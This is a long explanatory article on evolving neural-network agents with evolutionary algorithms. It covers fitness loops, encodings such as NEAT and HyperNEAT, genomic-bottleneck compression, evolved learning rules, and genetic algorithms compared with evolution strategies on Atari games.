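# Evolving general-purpose agents: evolutionary methods and fitness measured across many tasks

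## What evolving an agent involves, and what "general" can mean

Neuroevolution produces artificial neural networks with evolutionary algorithms, a family of search methods modelled on Darwinian selection. A neural network consists of simple units (neurons) joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. The weights largely determine how the network responds to its inputs. When the inputs describe an environment and the outputs act on it, as when a network steers a robot or plays a video game, researchers call the network an agent. Most networks today get their weights from gradient descent, in which a program calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and then makes those changes. An evolutionary algorithm instead keeps a collection of candidates, tests each one, and makes new candidates from those that did best.

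An evolutionary method breeds genomes, which are stored descriptions of the candidates. In the simplest case, a genome is a list of the network's weights; in an indirect encoding, it holds a rule that a program uses to generate them. The genomes present at one time form the population. *Neuroevolution*, a 2020 encyclopedia entry by Miikkulainen, describes the loop that most methods share. A program builds a network from each genome, runs it in the task and records its performance as a number, the fitness. Fitness might be the number of games won, a network's accuracy after training, or the survival rate of simulated animals. The program then makes offspring from the fittest genomes by randomly changing copies of them (mutation) and by mixing parts of two of them (crossover, or recombination). The offspring replace the least fit members, and the next generation begins. According to *Neuroevolution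 in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014), a run usually lasts hundreds or thousands of generations.

Selection therefore looks at what the network did, while inheritance passes on only the genome.

### One generation in numbers

In an invented example small enough to check by hand, a robot stands 8 metres from a charger. Its network is a single neuron that receives the distance *d* to the charger and outputs *w* × *d* + *b*, the number of metres to drive towards it. The genome is the pair of numbers *w* and *b*. Each candidate makes two moves, and its fitness is 10 minus its final distance from the charger. The first population is four random genomes.

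| Candidate | *w* | *b* | Distance after move 1 | Distance after move 2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 5 | 2.75 | 7.25 |
| C | −0.5 | 0 | 12 | 18 | −8 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

C's negative weight sends the robot the wrong way. The algorithm keeps A and B and replaces C and D with two new candidates. The first, E, is made by crossover. It takes *w* from A and *b* from B, stops half a metre from the charger and scores 9.5, more than either parent. The second, F, is made by mutation. The algorithm copies A and adds a small random number, here +0.1, to *w*. F ends 1.28 metres from the charger and scores 8.72. Average fitness rises from 3.31 to 8.37 in one generation.

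No step of this procedure worked out that *w* ought to rise. Had the draw been −0.1, the mutant would have scored 7.12, less than its parent, and would probably have left no offspring. (Many algorithms also leave selection partly to chance, so that a fitter genome is only more likely to reproduce.)

Now suppose the robot starts 2 metres from the charger. Candidate E reaches the charger on its first move but then drives a metre past it, because its *b* of 1 keeps it moving even at distance zero. E scores 9, below A's 9.5 and F's 9.68, although it was the best of the three from 8 metres. A fitness value ranks candidates only on the task where it was measured, so ranking them on other tasks requires more trials.

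### What the loop needs, and what it costs

The loop needs a score for each candidate, and Risi and Togelius point out that any numeric evaluation of quality will do. It does not need a gradient. The final distance in the charger example, 8(1 − *w*)² − *b*(2 − *w*), is easy to differentiate, but a video game that ends in a win or a loss provides no such formula and no list of correct moves. Miikkulainen traces the field's early motivation to such tasks, where nobody knows the best actions and feedback comes only after many of them.

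Reinforcement learning, the main rival in such tasks, also needs only rewards. It typically works out which actions led to reward and makes those actions more likely, often with gradients. Evolution scores the whole trial without assigning credit to individual actions, which helps when the quality being scored is not a property of any single output. For instance, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) scores how well a language model's direct answer agrees with a separate "meta answer". The paper argues that standard training, which corrects the error of one output at a time, cannot optimise that agreement directly. It instead uses an evolution strategy, a search that repeatedly perturbs one set of parameters and moves towards the perturbations that scored well.

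Because evolution doesn't need gradients, it can also change parts of an agent that don't vary smoothly. For example, a mutation can add a neuron, remove a layer or alter the network's learning rule.

Evolution requires many evaluations. A population of 100 over 1,000 generations takes 100,000 trials, each a complete game or robot run that gives the algorithm a single number. Much of this effort is wasted. *Designing neural networks through neuroevolution*, a review by Stanley, Clune and colleagues (2019), notes that some mutations leave a network's behaviour unchanged while others wreck it, for example by making it give the same output for every input. Evolution needed more experience than some reinforcement-learning algorithms to reach the same level. Its trials are independent, though, so a thousand machines can run a thousand of them at once, and the review reports that runs finished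 in hours instead of days when enough computers were available. Physical robots can't be sped up this way, so engineers usually evolve controllers in simulation and transfer them afterwards, which Miikkulainen calls a crucial limitation.

Evolved networks are also hard to understand. The search returns a network and its score, but no explanation of how the network earns that score. Risi and Togelius give this as the main reason for a game developer to choose another method. They point out that people cannot easily tell what an evolved network does by looking at it, and that its behaviour is very hard to predict when evolution runs inside a game.

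### Three things called "general"

Papers on evolved agents apply the word "general" to three different properties, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

A *general method* is an algorithm that can produce a separate, good agent for each of many tasks. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) evaluated four neuroevolution algorithms and three ways of representing the game state on 61 Atari 2600 games. The paper's project page defines general game players as "learning algorithms capable of performing many different tasks" without reprogramming or task-specific knowledge. Here "general" describes the algorithm rather than the networks it produces, because evolution starts again for each game. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software that connects learning programs to these games,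 proposed testing such methods by tuning them on a few games and then running them on games the researchers have not used before, ideally only once and with no adjustments afterwards.

An evolutionary method can be useful across tasks even when the designs it produces are not. Stanley and colleagues describe a case in which researchers evolved the internal design of a memory unit for networks that predict the next word of a text. With the same number of adjustable parameters, the evolved unit did 15% better than the standard hand-designed one. It did no better than the standard unit at predicting music, but when the researchers ran evolution again on music, they got a new design and a 12% improvement.

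A *generalist agent* is one fixed agent that handles many tasks. Kelly and Heywood (2018), in *Emergent Tangled Program Graphs in Multi-Task Learning*, evolved a single control policy that plays three Atari games. Their agents are made of small programs instead of neurons, but the loop is the same. The programs are grouped into teams. Each program in a team reads the game state and outputs a number, and the program with the highest number passes control to another team or selects an action. Different parts of the graph of teams can therefore handle different situations. Kelly and Heywood also report a policy that plays five games and beats the results of DQN, a well-known reinforcement-learning system trained by gradient descent, even though DQN was trained separately on each game. The reported result is strong, but it covers far fewer games than the 61 in the Atari study.

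The choice of benchmark can hide this property. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026) extends these graphs to continuous movements. It starts from the hypothesis that MuJoCo, a standard set of simulated-robot tasks, places no multi-task demands on an agent in its original form. If so, an agent built to divide its work among tasks would have no use for that ability on the original benchmark.

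A *general learner* is an agent that picks up new tasks during its lifetime, after evolution has fixed its genome. Its neural network is "plastic", meaning that its weights change with use. In the simplest scheme, the Hebbian rule, the weight between two neurons changes by η × *x*ᵢ × *x*ⱼ, where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the neurons' activities and η is the connection's learning rate. Evolution can set η for each connection, so it selects how the agent learns as well as how it initially behaves. In one early experiment, evolved networks used plastic connections to remember where the food was in a simple maze.

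If the program writes the weights such a network learns back into its genome, the process is called Lamarckian, after the biologist Lamarck, who believed that organisms inherit acquired traits. If the program discards the learned weights, learning still affects which networks reproduce, because those that learn well score well. This is called the Baldwin effect.

One obstacle specific to lifetime learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new skill overwrites an old one. Stanley and colleagues cite evolved networks that avoid it entirely by switching plasticity on and off region by region, but note that both the networks and the problems were simple. Progress here is also harder to measure. In *Born to Learn*, a survey of evolved plastic networks, Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi (2017) observe that these experiments use a wide range of performance measures because their aims are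 sometimes as loose as more "adaptability" or "behavioral complexity".

A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. An algorithm may do well on 61 games, one at a time, without producing a network that can play two. The five-game policy may be unable to learn a sixth, and a network that learns where the food is may be unable to learn anything else. Some systems fall between these categories. Stanley and colleagues describe one that recognises handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Evolution designed a set of modules shared by all the alphabets and a separate arrangement of those modules for each. The system did 14% better on average than networks of similar size trained on one alphabet each, so learning the alphabets together clearly helped, even though each had its own arrangement.

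The fitness measure depends on the kind of agent wanted. Someone who wants a specialist for each task can score each candidate on that task alone. Selecting a generalist means running every candidate on several tasks and basing selection on several scores. For a general learner, the trial has to contain something to learn, such as the location of food that moves between runs. If the food stays in place, an agent that follows a fixed route can score as well as one that remembers where it found food.

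### From small networks to language models

By the 1980s both neural networks and evolutionary algorithms were well established, and researchers began to ask whether evolution could produce neural networks. They first evolved the weights of small networks of fixed shape, but soon evolved the shape as well, and then the rules by which a network learns. An influential algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) made it practical to start with simple networks and grow them, partly by giving new structures time to improve before they had to compete with established ones. In this period, evolution found the first running gait for Sony's robot dog Aibo, and an evolved checkers player, Blondie24, reached human master level. Physicists at the Tevatron collider used NEAT to help make the most accurate measurement of the top quark's mass up to that time. All the networks were tiny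 by later standards, with hundreds or thousands of connections.

Most researchers doubted that evolving network weights could go much further until 2017, when Salimans and colleagues showed that an evolution strategy could set more than four million weights and compete with the best deep reinforcement learning on Atari games. A plain genetic algorithm, which doesn't even estimate a gradient, then did about as well. Both results support evolution as a general method.

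The 2019 review comes from this moment and is openly hopeful. Stanley and colleagues describe it as an account of their own "particular passions", not a dispassionate history. They expected ideas once confined to small networks to take off as computing power grew, with much larger plastic networks among the first results. In the longer term, they hoped for open-ended algorithms, which would keep producing new and more complex things indefinitely, as life on Earth has done. They raised the possibility that only such a process can reach human-level AI, and predicted that neuroevolution would play an important role in getting there. They also conceded a "considerable qualitative gap" between the products of nature and those of their algorithms.

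Six years later that role was still small in the most widely used AI systems. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as the dominant way to fine-tune large language models (to adjust them after their initial training on text). It says most researchers had overlooked evolution strategies because they believed the method could not handle models of that size. The field's first textbook (announced in Miikkulainen, *neuroevolution book*, 2025) covers the optimisation of generative models alongside the older work on building agents. Researchers now use evolution to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters, as Qiu and colleagues did, and to rewrite the prompts, tools and control code through which a language model acts. In both uses, evolution starts from a network that has already gained broad abilities through gradient descent.

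## Choosing how the genome describes the network

The charger robot's genome listed both of its network's weights. Such a list, called a direct encoding, lets evolution adjust each weight separately, but it grows with the network. An indirect encoding instead stores a rule for generating the weights. The rule can stay small however large the network becomes, and one mutation to it can change thousands of weights at once. Whether that helps depends on how much repetition the task contains and on how much of an earlier solution the agent has to keep.

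### Genomes that list every weight

In the simplest arrangement, a person fixes the network's topology (its neurons and the connections between them) and evolution sets only the weights. Conventional neuroevolution does this with mutation and crossover, as in the charger example. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws each generation from a bell-shaped distribution over the weights. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates and records which weights tended to change together in successful steps.

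Fixing the topology means guessing how large a network the task needs. NEAT avoids this guess by evolving the topology along with the weights. It starts from small networks, and its mutations can alter a weight, connect two neurons or add a neuron. Larger networks therefore appear gradually and persist only if they score well enough.

Crossover becomes difficult once networks differ in shape. Suppose both parents have one neuron that detects walls and another that detects food, but their genomes store the two in opposite orders. An offspring that takes the first neuron from one parent and the second from the other may have two wall detectors and no food detector. NEAT handles this with history markers. When a mutation creates a new connection, the program gives it a number, and descendants inherit the number with the connection. During crossover the program lines up the parents' connections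 by number, so it doesn't have to work out which parts of the two networks correspond.

A new neuron also tends to lower a network's score at first, because evolution hasn't yet tuned its weights. NEAT groups similar networks into species and makes the members of each species share their fitness. This keeps one successful design from taking over the population and gives unusual designs a few generations to improve.

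### Genomes that generate weights from positions

NEAT still stores a separate entry for each connection. HyperNEAT, which builds on it, does not. A person places the agent's neurons at points on flat grids, and a second, smaller network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) computes each weight from the positions of the two neurons it joins:

*w* = CPPN(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂)

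Here (*x*₁, *y*₁) is the position of the sending neuron and (*x*₂, *y*₂) is the position of the receiving neuron. The program runs the CPPN for every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, fills in all the weights and tests the network on the task. The network's score is the CPPN's fitness. NEAT then evolves the population of CPPNs, adding nodes and changing weights as it would for any other network.

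The nodes of a CPPN apply different mathematical functions. A Gaussian, which is a symmetrical bump, produces symmetrical weight patterns, and a sine wave produces repeating ones. Feeding the sine into the Gaussian gives a row of symmetrical motifs. *On The Performance Of Indirect Encoding Across The Continuum Of Regularity* (Clune, Stanley and colleagues, 2011) compares this with the growth of an embryo, where chemical gradients mark each cell's position, which helps determine what the cell becomes. In some insects, for example, a front segment should grow antennae and a rear one a stinger.

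For example, a network might have five input neurons in a row at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and five output neurons at the same positions in a parallel row. If the CPPN is a single Gaussian, *w* = exp(−(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²), each input has a weight of 1 to the output directly opposite, 0.37 to outputs one step away and 0.02 to outputs two steps away. This one expression sets all 25 weights, and it would set a million if each row had a thousand neurons. A mutation that halves the difference inside the Gaussian raises every weight between neurons one step apart from 0.37 to 0.78. In a direct encoding, the same change would take a separate mutation for each weight.

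Suppose one of the five sensors is broken and the agent would do better to ignore it. In a direct encoding, evolution can set that sensor's weights to zero and leave the others alone. The CPPN would need an extra term that applies only at that sensor's position.

Neuron positions help when they correspond to something in the task. In checkers, connections between diagonally adjacent squares may need different weights from those between distant squares, and a CPPN can express that difference once for the whole board. However, a person has to place the neurons, and the inputs of many tasks have no natural layout.

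### Four algorithms on 61 Atari games

Hausknecht and colleagues compared conventional neuroevolution, CMA-ES, NEAT and HyperNEAT on 61 Atari games, evolving a separate policy for each game. A candidate's fitness was its score in one episode lasting at most 50,000 frames, or about 13 minutes. With a population of 100 over 150 generations, evolving each policy took 15,000 episodes.

The agents received the state of the game in three forms. The most compact form recorded the positions of objects on 8 × 10 grids, one for each class of object. To prepare it, the researchers played each game, saved pictures of the objects they met and sorted them into at most eight classes, such as ghosts or cars. A program then looked for these objects on the screen. The pixel form reduced the screen to eight colours and 16 × 21 positions, with one grid for each colour, and needed no such preparation. The third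 form replaced the screen with random noise, to test how far an agent could get by memorising moves.

Scoring scales differ greatly between games, so the study converted each score to a z-score, (score − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the algorithms' scores on that game. A z-score of 1 is one standard deviation above the mean.

| Algorithm | Objects | Noise | Pixels |
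|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.67 | 0.09 | not run |
| HyperNEAT | 0.34 | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| CMA-ES | 0.21 | not run | not run |
| Conventional neuroevolution | 0.08 | −0.12 | not run |

NEAT had the best average on the compact object inputs. Its lead over conventional neuroevolution and CMA-ES was statistically significant, but its lead over HyperNEAT was not. The comparison with conventional neuroevolution is the most informative, because the two algorithms were set up to differ only in whether the topology could evolve. The comparison with CMA-ES is harder to interpret because, according to the study's list of parameters, CMA-ES worked with grids of only 4 × 5, which limited its networks to 3,560 weights, while the other algorithms had up to 52,640.

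An average over 61 games also hides a lot of variation. With object inputs, NEAT achieved the study's best evolved score on 17 games, HyperNEAT on 14, conventional neuroevolution on 10 and CMA-ES on 8. Every algorithm scored zero on Pitfall, where the first treasure is many screens from the start. If no candidate reaches it, selection has no successful candidates to favor, whatever the encoding.

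Only HyperNEAT ran on pixels, and the size of the networks explains why. Eight colour grids of 16 × 21 make 2,688 inputs. The hidden layer is another 16 × 21 grid, with 336 neurons, and every input connects to every hidden neuron:

8 × 16 × 21 × 16 × 21 = 2,688 × 336 = 903,168 weights

Connections to as many as 18 outputs add 6,048 more, for a total of 909,216. With the direct encodings, crossover had to combine lists of that length, which Hausknecht and colleagues found computationally intractable. CMA-ES also has to record how each weight varies with every other, and for 909,216 weights that table would have about 827 billion entries. HyperNEAT mutates and recombines only small CPPNs, then uses each one to set the weights of the large network.

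HyperNEAT could run on pixels, but it did not always play well. With pixels it scored 43,734 on Up 'n Down, more than four times NEAT's score with objects. On Pong, however, it scored −17.4, close to the −20.7 of random play, while NEAT with objects scored 15.2. On Breakout it scored 2.8 to NEAT's 43.6. Across all the games, HyperNEAT did not do significantly better with pixels than with noise. With pixels it did significantly better than SARSA(λ), an older reinforcement learning method, on the 55 games where the study could compare them, but the evolved agents had three times as many episodes.

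The barrier at 900,000 weights was specific to these algorithms. In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such and colleagues used a simple genetic algorithm to set more than four million weights directly, without crossover or a table of relations between weights. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to train a network with 3.3 million weights to play Beam Rider from screen images of 80 × 80 pixels. Network size alone is therefore no longer a sufficient reason to choose an indirect encoding.

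### Regular and irregular problems

One possible advantage of an indirect encoding is that evolution can solve part of a problem once and reuse the solution. Earlier comparisons had often favoured indirect encodings, but they used problems that were highly regular or whose regularity nobody had measured. Clune and colleagues therefore built test problems in which they could vary the amount of repetition.

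In the simplest test, evolution had to reproduce the 81 weights of a given network connecting a 3 × 3 grid of inputs to a 3 × 3 grid of outputs. A chosen percentage of the weights shared one random value, and each of the others had its own. At 0% there was no shared value to exploit, while at 100% a CPPN that always output the same number would solve the problem. The direct encoding in this test was a version of NEAT that could not add neurons, so both methods filled in weights for the same network. Each method ran for 1,000 generations with a population of 1,000.

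After 100 generations, HyperNEAT was ahead when at least 60% of the weights shared a value. By the end, the direct encoding was ahead at every percentage up to 80%, the two were tied at 90%, and HyperNEAT was ahead only at 100%. The direct encoding performed the same at every percentage because it had to find each weight separately.

The 90% version, in which about 73 of the 81 weights share a value, shows what went wrong. HyperNEAT found that value quickly but did not produce the eight or so exceptions in hundreds of further generations. This is the broken-sensor problem from the earlier example on a slightly larger scale.

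In this test, the best value of each weight did not depend on the others, which is rarely true of a working controller. Clune and colleagues added interactions between weights in a second problem, where a network had to copy each of 49 inputs to its own assigned output. The correct solution has 49 positive weights and sets the other 2,352 to zero. HyperNEAT solved the most regular version, with every target in the same row and column as its input, in eight of ten runs. It also beat the direct encoding on every other version, including the one with targets scattered at random. The scattered version still repeats one pattern 49 times, with a single connection on and the rest off. A problem that looks irregular in one respect can therefore have enough repetition in another to favour an indirect encoding.

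Walking robots have both properties, because their legs are alike but manufacturing makes each joint slightly different. Many researchers had found that evolution could produce a controller for one leg but not for several, so they evolved a controller for one leg and copied it to the rest. With an indirect encoding, evolution can find that repetition without manual copying. Clune and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, some of which had a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees. HyperNEAT's advantage over the direct encodings again grew with regularity.

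They also combined the two approaches in HybrID, an algorithm that evolves a regular pattern with HyperNEAT and then lets a direct encoding modify individual weights. HybrID matched HyperNEAT on regular problems and beat it on problems with some irregularity. In the original version, a person had to decide when to switch from one encoding to the other. Helms and Clune (2017), in *Improving HybrID*, tested two ways to remove that decision, one of which switches automatically.

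### Building on an earlier solution

Regularity is a poor basis for choosing an encoding when an agent has to learn a task in stages. In *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could learn a hard task by first learning easier ones. In one of their tasks, a network has to report whether the number of ones among its inputs is odd. It starts with two inputs and gets another each time it answers every case correctly. A network that solves the problem for two inputs can be reused for three by applying it to the first two inputs, then to the result and the third input.

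NEAT and CMA-ES solved every level, but HyperNEAT's performance fell quickly after the early ones, even though such repetition ought to suit it. In a harder circuit task with nine levels, each new level also required every operation learned so far. CMA-ES completed the task, NEAT stopped at the fifth level, and HyperNEAT again fell behind early.

Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to the indirect encoding, which makes it hard to build on earlier solutions. In the row of five sensors, a mutation that improves one connection also changes others that were already correct, which could explain the difficulty. Neuron placement may also have contributed, because the inputs to a logic circuit have no obvious geometry.

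The pattern was similar in a maze where a simple robot had to pass seven points in order. NEAT reached five on average, and HyperNEAT and CMA-ES reached about three. But when an ant-like robot with legs replaced the simple one, NEAT reached only the first point.

Large changes to a network can also be useful. Another maze contained a local optimum, a behaviour that scores worse after any small change even though a much better behaviour exists. The robot was rewarded for getting closer to the food, but this brought it up against a wall, and it had to move away before it could reach the food. HyperNEAT got the robot to the food, while PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, left it at the wall. Nisioti and colleagues attribute the difference to the large jumps in behaviour that an indirect encoding permits.

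The advantage disappeared in a larger maze with several traps, and when the ant replaced the simple robot. The comparison was with PPO, so it doesn't show that HyperNEAT escapes traps better than NEAT or CMA-ES would. For the larger maze, Nisioti and colleagues suggest evolutionary methods that deliberately keep behaviours varied, whichever encoding they use.

### The genomic bottleneck

Animals cannot inherit a complete list of their neural connections unless they have very few neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302, and listing which of them connect takes about 90,000 bits, far less than the roughly 200 million its genome could hold. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that listing the connections of the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, while the human genome holds about 10⁹. They call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Yet animals are born with elaborate skills, such as a spider's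 ability to build a web. Shuvaev and colleagues ask whether compressing a network into a small genome could also improve it.

Their genome is a small network, the g-network, which generates the weights of a larger one, the p-network (for phenotype, the organism that a genome produces). Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them, much as a CPPN does with positions. In the network that recognises handwritten digits, each label has 10 bits, so the g-network has 20 inputs. The input neurons' labels encode their positions in the image, while the hidden neurons' labels are arbitrary numbers.

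The aim is to minimise

*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + γ*H*(*G*)

where *E*₀(*G*) is the error of the p-network generated by genome *G* before it has learned anything, *H*(*G*) is the complexity of the genome, which they approximate by its number of parameters, and γ sets how much a larger genome counts against the result. In practice they fixed the size of the g-network and reduced the error as far as they could.

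Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop, which stands for learning during a lifetime, trains the p-network briefly on the task, starting from random weights in the first round. The outer loop, which stands for evolution, then trains the g-network to reproduce the improved weights as closely as its size allows. The next round starts from this imperfect copy. The handwritten-digit experiment ran for 500 rounds. Both loops use gradient descent, with no population or selection, and the process is Lamarckian because learned weights feed back into the genome. The experiments are evidence about what a small genome can hold, but they don't test whether mutation and selection would find such a genome.

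The table compares the generated networks' accuracy before any learning with the accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training. A randomly initialised network is about 10% accurate on both tasks.

| Task | Weights | Compression | Before learning | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
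| Small colour photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

On Beam Rider, the generated network played almost as well in its first episode as the fully trained one, at compressions up to about 3,500-fold. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights of the digit network, its initial accuracy fell to chance, so the g-network had stored the arrangement of the weights, not just their typical sizes. The small genome improved initial performance but did not speed up learning. On the photographs, compressed and random networks followed the same learning curve, but the compressed ones started further along it.

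A compression ratio depends on how many more weights the original network had than it needed. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) report that a single layer of 7,840 weights recognises the same digits with 93% accuracy. The g-network with 322-fold compression has 1,973 parameters, about a quarter as many as that single layer.

Barabási and colleagues model their genome on the proteins by which neurons recognise their partners. Each neuron has an expression level for each of *G* genes, and a *G* × *G* table gives the strength of attraction between every pair of genes. Multiplying these together produces the weights. Nine genes were enough to match the 93% accuracy of the single layer, but this genome had about 90% as many parameters as the weights it replaced. When a gene's expression depended on the neuron's distance from a centre, each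 gene needed only three numbers, and accuracy passed 80% with less than 2% of the original parameters. As with HyperNEAT, using distance works because the inputs form a picture.

#### Transfer to new tasks

Shuvaev and colleagues expected a small genome to keep what was generally useful and drop the rest. But in their first test, a g-network trained on digits did not help with pictures of clothing. The resulting network learned somewhat more slowly than a random one.

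Transfer worked better from colour photographs to house numbers. Copying all the weights of an uncompressed network cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. The g-network did equally well with 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than a random start. The early layers of an image network detect simple features that many pictures share, while the last layers are specific to the categories it learned. Compression did not make the last layers less specific.

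They found a similar benefit in a simulated running robot, the HalfCheetah. Ordinary training often produced odd gaits that scored well, such as the robot sliding on its back. Networks generated from a genome 4.9 times smaller ran in the conventional way. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, both kinds of network performed poorly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much faster. The result is suggestive at most, because it comes from four training runs and a mild compression.

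Too much compression can lower accuracy. Barabási and colleagues trained genomes to produce networks that could tell five new written characters apart after seeing one example of each. An uncompressed network reached 89.5% accuracy. Tenfold compression raised this slightly to 90.5%, but accuracy fell to 86.1% with 500-fold compression and 83.2% with 1,000-fold compression. The compressed networks avoided the overfitting that lowered the uncompressed network's accuracy as training continued.

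### Genomes that encode learning rules

All these genomes specify weights for a network of a particular shape. A list of weights for a Pong player can't be used in a robot with a different number of sensors, and even with a CPPN, someone has to lay out the new inputs. A genome that encodes a rule for how connections change can avoid this problem, because the same rule can apply to any connection.

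Such a genome can be very small. In 1991 David Chalmers evolved a single learning rule with 10 parameters for simple associations between inputs and outputs. At the other extreme, evolution can find a separate rule for every connection. Risi and Stanley considered this a significant problem. They argued that the rules probably form regular patterns across a network, as weights do, and adapted HyperNEAT to generate them.

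*Structurally Flexible Neural Networks* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2024) uses an intermediate approach. Its genome has 565 parameters and describes three types of neuron and three types of connection, for the input, hidden and output parts of the network. Each connection holds four numbers that act as its weights. After every step, a small recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, updates those numbers using the activity of the two neurons the connection joins and the reward the agent has just received. Connections of the same type share an update rule, but each keeps its own memory, so their weights can diverge.

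At the start of a lifetime, the program assembles 32 neurons, leaves out half of the possible connections at random and gives the rest small random weights. The agent then has eight episodes to organise itself. CMA-ES evolved the parameters on three standard control problems at once: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-jointed arm and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. These have four, six and two inputs respectively, and the agent is not told which task it has been given.

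The main obstacle is what Pedersen and colleagues call the symmetry dilemma. Sharing one rule lets a network take any number of inputs in any order, but neurons that follow the same rule and receive the same signals tend to become identical, and a network of identical neurons can represent very little. Random gaps in the wiring help neurons stay different by giving them different inputs. Evolution made no progress without the gaps, and only modest progress when the network had gaps but just one type of neuron and one type of connection. The full design was the only one of four that improved on all three tasks, in five runs of each.

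The random wiring also kept the genome from relying on one wiring pattern. The evolved networks still worked when the researchers shuffled the order of inputs and outputs, even though that order had stayed fixed throughout evolution. A genome evolved with a single wiring pattern did well with that pattern but badly with others.

One genome here produces agents for three tasks with different numbers of inputs and actions, and each agent learns its task from experience. That comes closer to a general learner than a list of weights for one Atari game. But the tasks are small, with at most six inputs and two or three actions, and the agents were tested only on the tasks they had evolved on. Pedersen and colleagues expect the symmetry dilemma to worsen with more inputs, and perhaps with continuous actions.

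### What speaks for each encoding

A direct encoding with a fixed topology makes the fewest assumptions and is a sensible starting point when the designer has a reasonable idea of the network's size. It suits tasks with many exceptions and tasks that an agent masters in stages, because evolution can add to a solution without disturbing the rest of it. Searching over topologies as well can waste trials, as in the circuit task, which CMA-ES completed and NEAT did not.

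NEAT is worth that extra search when the inputs are compact and the right network size is unknown. The Atari games and the simple robot's maze meet both conditions. NEAT failed with the ant, so it is a less certain choice for complex bodies.

HyperNEAT is easiest to justify when the inputs or outputs have a meaningful layout and the same local solution applies in many places, as on a game board or in a robot with similar legs. If the parts differ slightly, HybrID is the safer choice. For tasks presented in stages, the 2025 results are evidence against using HyperNEAT, even when later stages repeat earlier ones.

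A genome such as the g-network suits agents that must perform well from their first trial, particularly if related tasks will share their early processing. Moderate compression is probably better if the agent will go on to learn. These experiments did not test whether such a genome can be evolved without gradients.

Encoding the learning rule suits a generalist whose tasks have different sensors and actions, because it is the only one of these encodings in which the genome does not depend on the number of inputs. However, every agent starts out incompetent and needs several episodes to learn, so each fitness evaluation takes longer. In the experiment by Pedersen and colleagues, a generation required 3,072 episodes, with a population of 128, three tasks and eight episodes per task.

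## Choosing how to search: genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

A genetic algorithm breeds from the best members of a population, as in the charger example. An evolution strategy instead keeps a single network, tests many randomly altered versions of it and uses their scores to calculate one change to its weights. The two methods differ in how many trials they need, and sometimes in the kind of network they find.

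### A genetic algorithm for large networks

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, kept their genetic algorithm deliberately simple. For Atari games, it ran as follows:

1. Create about 1,000 networks with random weights.
2. Run each network for one game and use the game score as its fitness.
3. Keep the 20 highest scorers as parents. This is called truncation selection.
4. Make 1,000 offspring. For each one, pick a parent at random and add a small random number to every weight: θ′ = θ + *s* *e*. Here θ is the parent's list of weights, *e* is an equally long list of random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and *s* = 0.002 sets the size of the mutation.
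5. Run the ten best networks for 30 more games each, and copy the one with the highest average into the next generation unchanged. This network is called the elite.
6. Return to step 2.

Step 5 is a check against luck. Each game started after a random delay, so the same network could score differently from one game to the next, and the best of 1,000 single scores was probably partly due to chance. The algorithm did not apply this check to the 20 parents.

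Each of these networks has more than four million weights, so storing a thousand of them and sending them between machines would be slow. Such and colleagues stored random seeds instead. A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so the program can rebuild a network from the seeds for its first ancestor and each mutation since. Each seed takes 28 bits, so a network produced by 300 mutations needs about 1,050 bytes, compared with about 16 million bytes for its weights. Stored as seeds, the final Atari networks took up 8,000 to 50,000 times less space. The method works only for networks that evolved this way. Unlike an indirect encoding, it imposes no pattern on the weights.

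### What the simple algorithm achieved

The table gives scores for six of the 13 games in the study. A3C, like DQN, is a gradient-based reinforcement-learning method. Random search generates networks without selection and keeps the best one.

| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategy | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
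| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |

Excluding random search, A3C had the best score on four of the 13 games, and the other three methods each had the best score on three. The comparison is rough because DQN trained on 200 million frames and the others on a billion, and because the published A3C scores came from games with different starting positions.

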